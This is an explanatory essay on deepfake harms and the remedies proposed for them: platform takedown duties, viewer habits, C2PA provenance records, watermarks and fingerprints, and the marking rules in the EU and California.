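Deepfaked doctors in advertisements make the strongest case for holding platforms responsible. In 2024 the medical journal BMJ reported that scammers were using deepfakes of the British television doctors Hilary Jones, Michael Mosley and Rangan Chatterjee to sell products on social media. Jones employs someone to find the videos and get them removed, but they come back under other names. Scammers can avoid a toolmaker's restrictions by using an open model. Viewers may be ill and hoping for a cure, and they see a doctor they have trusted for years. But the platform is paid for each advertisement and can check the buyer before running it.

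Platforms also have a financial reason not to look too hard for misuse. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad, but even a much smaller share would be a lot of money to give up voluntarily.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules. The law places no duties on the makers of the software used to create deepfakes.

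Making platforms remove images is sensible when the software runs on home computers, but removal comes late. The victim has to find the image first, and the platform then has two days to act. Sidhu's alien clip drew 11 million views in one day. Civil-liberties groups also object that the law has no real penalty for false requests, so a platform in a hurry may take down lawful pictures too. The risk seems worth taking for intimate images, where a wrongful removal usually does much less harm than a wrongful delay. It would be a bad model for political video, because a politician could use the same procedure to remove genuine footage in the last two days of a campaign.

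### What is left for viewers

Riparbelli wanted viewers to change as well. He said people have learned that a sentence isn't true just because somebody typed it, and would doubt a tweet from a random account announcing "World War IV". He thought they should now treat video the same way, presuming that "everything is a Hollywood film" and asking who made a clip, when, and whether the source is reputable. In his reply, Sidhu agreed that people would come to expect a record of where content came from, but he didn't address whether they should presume video is fiction.

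The objection is that such a habit would make false denials easier to believe, adding to the liar's dividend that already worries Gregory. WITNESS's *Sam Gregory on AI and Trust at TED Democracy* (2023) says he wants to move the burden of spotting fakes from individual users to the wider system.

The two men are closer than this suggests. Readers believe a bank statement or a newspaper they know and doubt an anonymous post, rather than presuming that all text is fiction, so Riparbelli is in effect describing trust in the source instead of the medium. That would have protected people from the fake Khan, since a voter could have checked with his party, and it is close to Sidhu's advice to look for another recording. But it is hard on people who have no reputation. For example, someone who films soldiers from a bedroom window and posts the clip from a new account for safety looks like the kind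 of source Riparbelli tells viewers to doubt.

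## Can provenance records and watermarks restore trust?

Someone filming soldiers from a bedroom window may have no reputation, but a signed record in the file could at least show that a phone camera took the clip. Sidhu expects such records to become normal. In December 2024 he told Riparbelli on The TED AI Show that "authenticating content will be the default" and that most new content would have provenance. He was slightly more cautious in his closing remarks, saying that everything online "might" soon come with a "digital birth certificate" showing where it came from and how it was made.

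### Riparbelli's database

Sidhu was agreeing with a proposal from Riparbelli, who said Synthesia was working with Adobe and other companies on C2PA, an open technical standard for provenance. Riparbelli imagined people registering each photo or video in a database of all the world's content. Platforms would look up every upload in the database and tell viewers who made it, when and with which tools. He thought a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, might suit this purpose, though he said he hated the word "blockchain".

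C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, doesn't need that database because it stores the signed record inside the file. Anyone's software can check the record against a published list of trusted signers. A blockchain would stop people from altering an entry later, but not from registering a false one.

### One photograph, from camera to feed

C2PA relies on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one pixel of an image produces a completely different string. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

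h = H(picture)

s = Sign(secret key, record containing h)

To check a picture, software recomputes its hash, compares it with the recorded hash h, and uses the public key to confirm that the signature s belongs to this record.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, crops it on a laptop and posts it.

1. The camera computes h and writes a record, which C2PA calls a manifest. This holds h along with claims about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. The camera signs the manifest with its secret key and stores it in the file.
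2. Cropping changes the picture, so the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA keeps the camera's manifest, lists the crop, computes a new hash and signs a second manifest. If the photographer used AI to fill in some sky, the software would list that too.
3. The platform compresses the picture and may discard both manifests. A more careful platform would keep them and sign a third to cover its own changes.
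4. If the manifests are gone, an invisible watermark can lead back to them, provided that the editing software added one and saved a copy of the manifest online. The watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that carries an ID number. A decoder reads the number and fetches the saved copy.

Software can also find the saved copy using a fingerprint, which adds nothing to the picture. It computes a "soft" hash from a simplified version of the image, so that near-identical pictures get the same value, and then searches a database for a match. Different pictures sometimes share a fingerprint, so a person should check the result.

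These repairs bring back something like Riparbelli's database, though each company can keep its own. The recovered manifest contains the hash of the picture before the platform compressed it, so the posted copy won't match. The software has probably found the right record, but it can't prove that nobody altered the picture along the way.

### What a record can tell a viewer

| What the software finds | What a viewer may conclude | What remains uncertain |
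|---|---|---|
| Valid record | Nobody has changed the file since the named signer signed it | Whether the signer's claims are true |
| Broken record | Something changed after signing | Whether it was a harmless resize or a forgery |
| No record | Almost nothing, as long as most files have none | Where the file came from and whether it is real |

The Cottingley fairy pictures were real photographs of cardboard cutouts, so a modern camera would have correctly signed them. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that a validated record doesn't prove that the content is true, and that viewers still have to decide how far they trust the signer.

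Signers can also make mistakes. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates after a user showed that its Z6 III camera could sign a picture it hadn't taken. A certificate identifies the owner of a signing key, and revoking it means that verification software should no longer accept that key. Revocation let Nikon withdraw trust, but it also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong.

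### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, but they are fairly frank about C2PA's limits. They imagined a company making a file in a secure data centre and protecting it with a signed manifest, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark and fingerprint pointed to a stored copy of the manifest. They then worked out what each check could return after various errors and attacks.

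Only 20 of the 60 possible combinations of results justify high confidence that the file is the one the company signed. In 16 of those, the manifest is still in the file and matches it. In the other four, the manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file exactly. A fingerprint alone never justifies high confidence.

Twenty out of 60 isn't a success rate, because some combinations are much more common than others. As Young and colleagues point out, most files will have no usable record until more people adopt C2PA. The exercise also didn't test how viewers react. It does show which results are strong enough to show the public, and the researchers recommend that public tools generally show only high-confidence ones. Forensic investigators could still see the weaker signals. This seems right for both groups, since someone scrolling through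 a feed could easily read "possible match" as "real".

The secure data centre is a big assumption. The owner of an ordinary computer can change almost any program on it, including the one that writes manifests, so a manifest made there may contain false claims even if its signature is valid. The researchers say a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence either, and that trustworthy capture needs a protected area in the device's hardware. Modern phones are better suited to this than PCs because they already isolate apps from one another and from the owner. Trustworthy offline capture matters for witnesses, who can't reach an online signing service if the government has shut down the internet, as Iran's did in January 2026.

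C2PA now gives certificates different security levels, but when the study came out, no guidance existed on how to show those levels to viewers.

The study also considers "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, someone might make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph. The manifest would accurately list the edit, but a platform that showed only an "AI" label would make the whole picture look fake. Meta did something similar by accident in 2024, when it put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs that people had only retouched. It changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained. Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original.

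Some synthetic media will never have a mark, particularly when people make it with open models on their own computers. Detection software is then the main technical option left. The researchers estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, while studies have found much lower performance for off-the-shelf image detectors. People will trust better detectors more, so they will be more badly misled when one misses a fake.

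### Sora 2's two marks

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it put a visible watermark on every video and signed C2PA data in every file. The company also kept internal search tools for tracing videos back to Sora. The watermark helped people who would never open a file's metadata, while the C2PA data held more detail and was much harder to forge.

Both had problems within weeks. Young and colleagues cite reports from that October that tools for removing the visible mark were spreading online. They also note that anyone can forge a visible mark, so its presence on a clip doesn't prove that AI made it. The same month, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA data intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

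OpenAI could not fix that alone. A toolmaker can sign every video it produces, but viewers benefit only if the platform keeps and displays the record.

### When a missing record becomes suspicious

Patchy adoption is the most obvious objection to provenance. Supporters can reply that a valid record is useful even when few other people have one. If Imran Khan's party had signed its videos, voters who knew this could have compared the boycott announcement with the signed videos, even if no one else in Pakistan used C2PA.

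The significance of a missing record, however, depends on how common records are. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, and that none of the fakes has a valid camera record. If 10% of the 950 real clips have one, then 855 real clips and 50 fakes don't. About 5.5% of the clips without a record are fake, barely more than the 5% overall, so a missing record gives viewers little reason to suspect a clip.

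If 90% of the real clips have records, only 95 real clips lack one, and fakes make up about 34% of the unrecorded clips. Unverified clips would then stand out, as Riparbelli predicted, but nearly two-thirds of them would still be real. Many of those real clips would come from people with old phones or good reasons to switch the feature off. A successful system could therefore hurt some of the people WITNESS exists to help by making their footage look suspicious. Young and colleagues share this worry and say that judging such footage may require other evidence.

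### Privacy and Gregory's "recipe"

The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, worries about how much these records might reveal. A name, place or time can stay in a file after its maker has forgotten about it. Exposing such details could be more dangerous for someone documenting police violence than being disbelieved.

Defenders of C2PA reply that a record doesn't have to name anyone. Google's Pixel 10 phone, for example, signs each picture with a different key, so that people can't use the keys to link a photographer's pictures. This helps against one kind of tracking, but not if the time and place in a record are enough to identify the person, or if editors and courts start to demand records from people who would rather not make them.

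Gregory wants provenance that addresses these risks. According to *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), Digital Watch's report on a panel he joined that July, he called for technology that shows the "recipe" of AI and human contributions to a piece of media, works across platforms and protects privacy. He acknowledged that this is technically hard, and expected that 99% of the time people would learn from this information only that they needn't care about the AI, because the content was entertainment or everyday communication.

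WITNESS also emphasizes privacy in the title of *Privacy-First Transparency*, its response to the first draft of the EU's marking code. In comments on India's draft rules, which proposed marks covering 10% of a picture's area, WITNESS urged the government to move past "AI or not-AI" binaries.

C2PA suits this approach better than a watermark, since a manifest can list each edit while many watermarks carry little more than an ID. But a full list of edits takes time to read, and feeds have little room for it. A short label that opens into the details would probably serve most people, as long as its wording doesn't make a retouched photograph sound like an invented one.

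### Europe's marking duties

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark the synthetic audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a way that software can read. The requirement took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so it has applied to those systems for only a few days.

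According to the law firm Cobalt, people and businesses that use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to clearly disclose that they did so, but nobody has to mark content that was already circulating before August. Neither duty requires cameras to sign real photographs.

A voluntary code published in June gives companies a way to meet the duties. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks, much as Young and colleagues recommend. Signing the code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law, because under the Council of the EU text such codes give no presumption of conformity.

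The loudest argument so far has been about text. Anthropic explains in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that its AI model Claude will use a secret key to make some of its random choices between equally suitable words. Anyone with the key can then estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a long passage. Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit it by region.

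In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, the technology writer Masnick (2026) objects that watermarking reduces every use of AI to a yes or no. He expects people who dislike AI to use watermarks to accuse others of cheating, including those who only wanted help with editing. The policy institute CEPA gives the example of an analyst who researches and argues a case, then asks AI to make the English sound natural. A watermark on that text wouldn't show that the ideas were the analyst's own.

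Anthropic concedes that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, but says light proofreading may leave too little to detect. The law exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but the research centre CREATe points out that the exemption doesn't forbid companies from marking such text.

Masnick's objection is strong for text, where a watermark can't show what the AI contributed, but weaker for images, where a signed manifest can. He also argues that deepfakes haven't turned out to be much of a problem, which is hard to accept given the scale of sexual deepfakes of women. Still, marking does little for those victims, because an intimate deepfake can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake.

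### How close is the default?

AI tools have come closest to Sidhu's forecast. Marking is now close to a default for the large commercial generators, and the law in Europe requires it. Around 190 organisations had signed the EU code by August 2026, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also attaches C2PA records to supported image files that Claude produces. Google uses its SynthID watermark on text, photos, audio and video, according to United Nations University.

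Cameras are further behind. By early 2026, the devices with built-in C2PA support included the Pixel 10, Leica M11-P, Canon EOS R1 and Nikon Z6 III. Apart from the Pixel, these are mostly expensive cameras for professionals and serious amateurs, and releasing a new model doesn't add C2PA support to the phones people already own. Sidhu said most content created would have provenance. That would require records from ordinary phones as well as AI companies.

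Platforms may be the weakest point in the provenance system. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted a Microsoft-made AI image carrying Content Credentials (the user-facing name for C2PA records) on several networks. LinkedIn displayed the record automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the uploader chose to add an AI label, which someone trying to deceive people wouldn't do.

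California's AI Transparency Act is meant to close some of these gaps. From January 2027, large platforms must detect and display provenance data, and keep it where technically feasible. From January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state must offer users the option of adding it. Many more real photographs would then carry the "birth certificate" Sidhu describes, although users could still leave the feature off.
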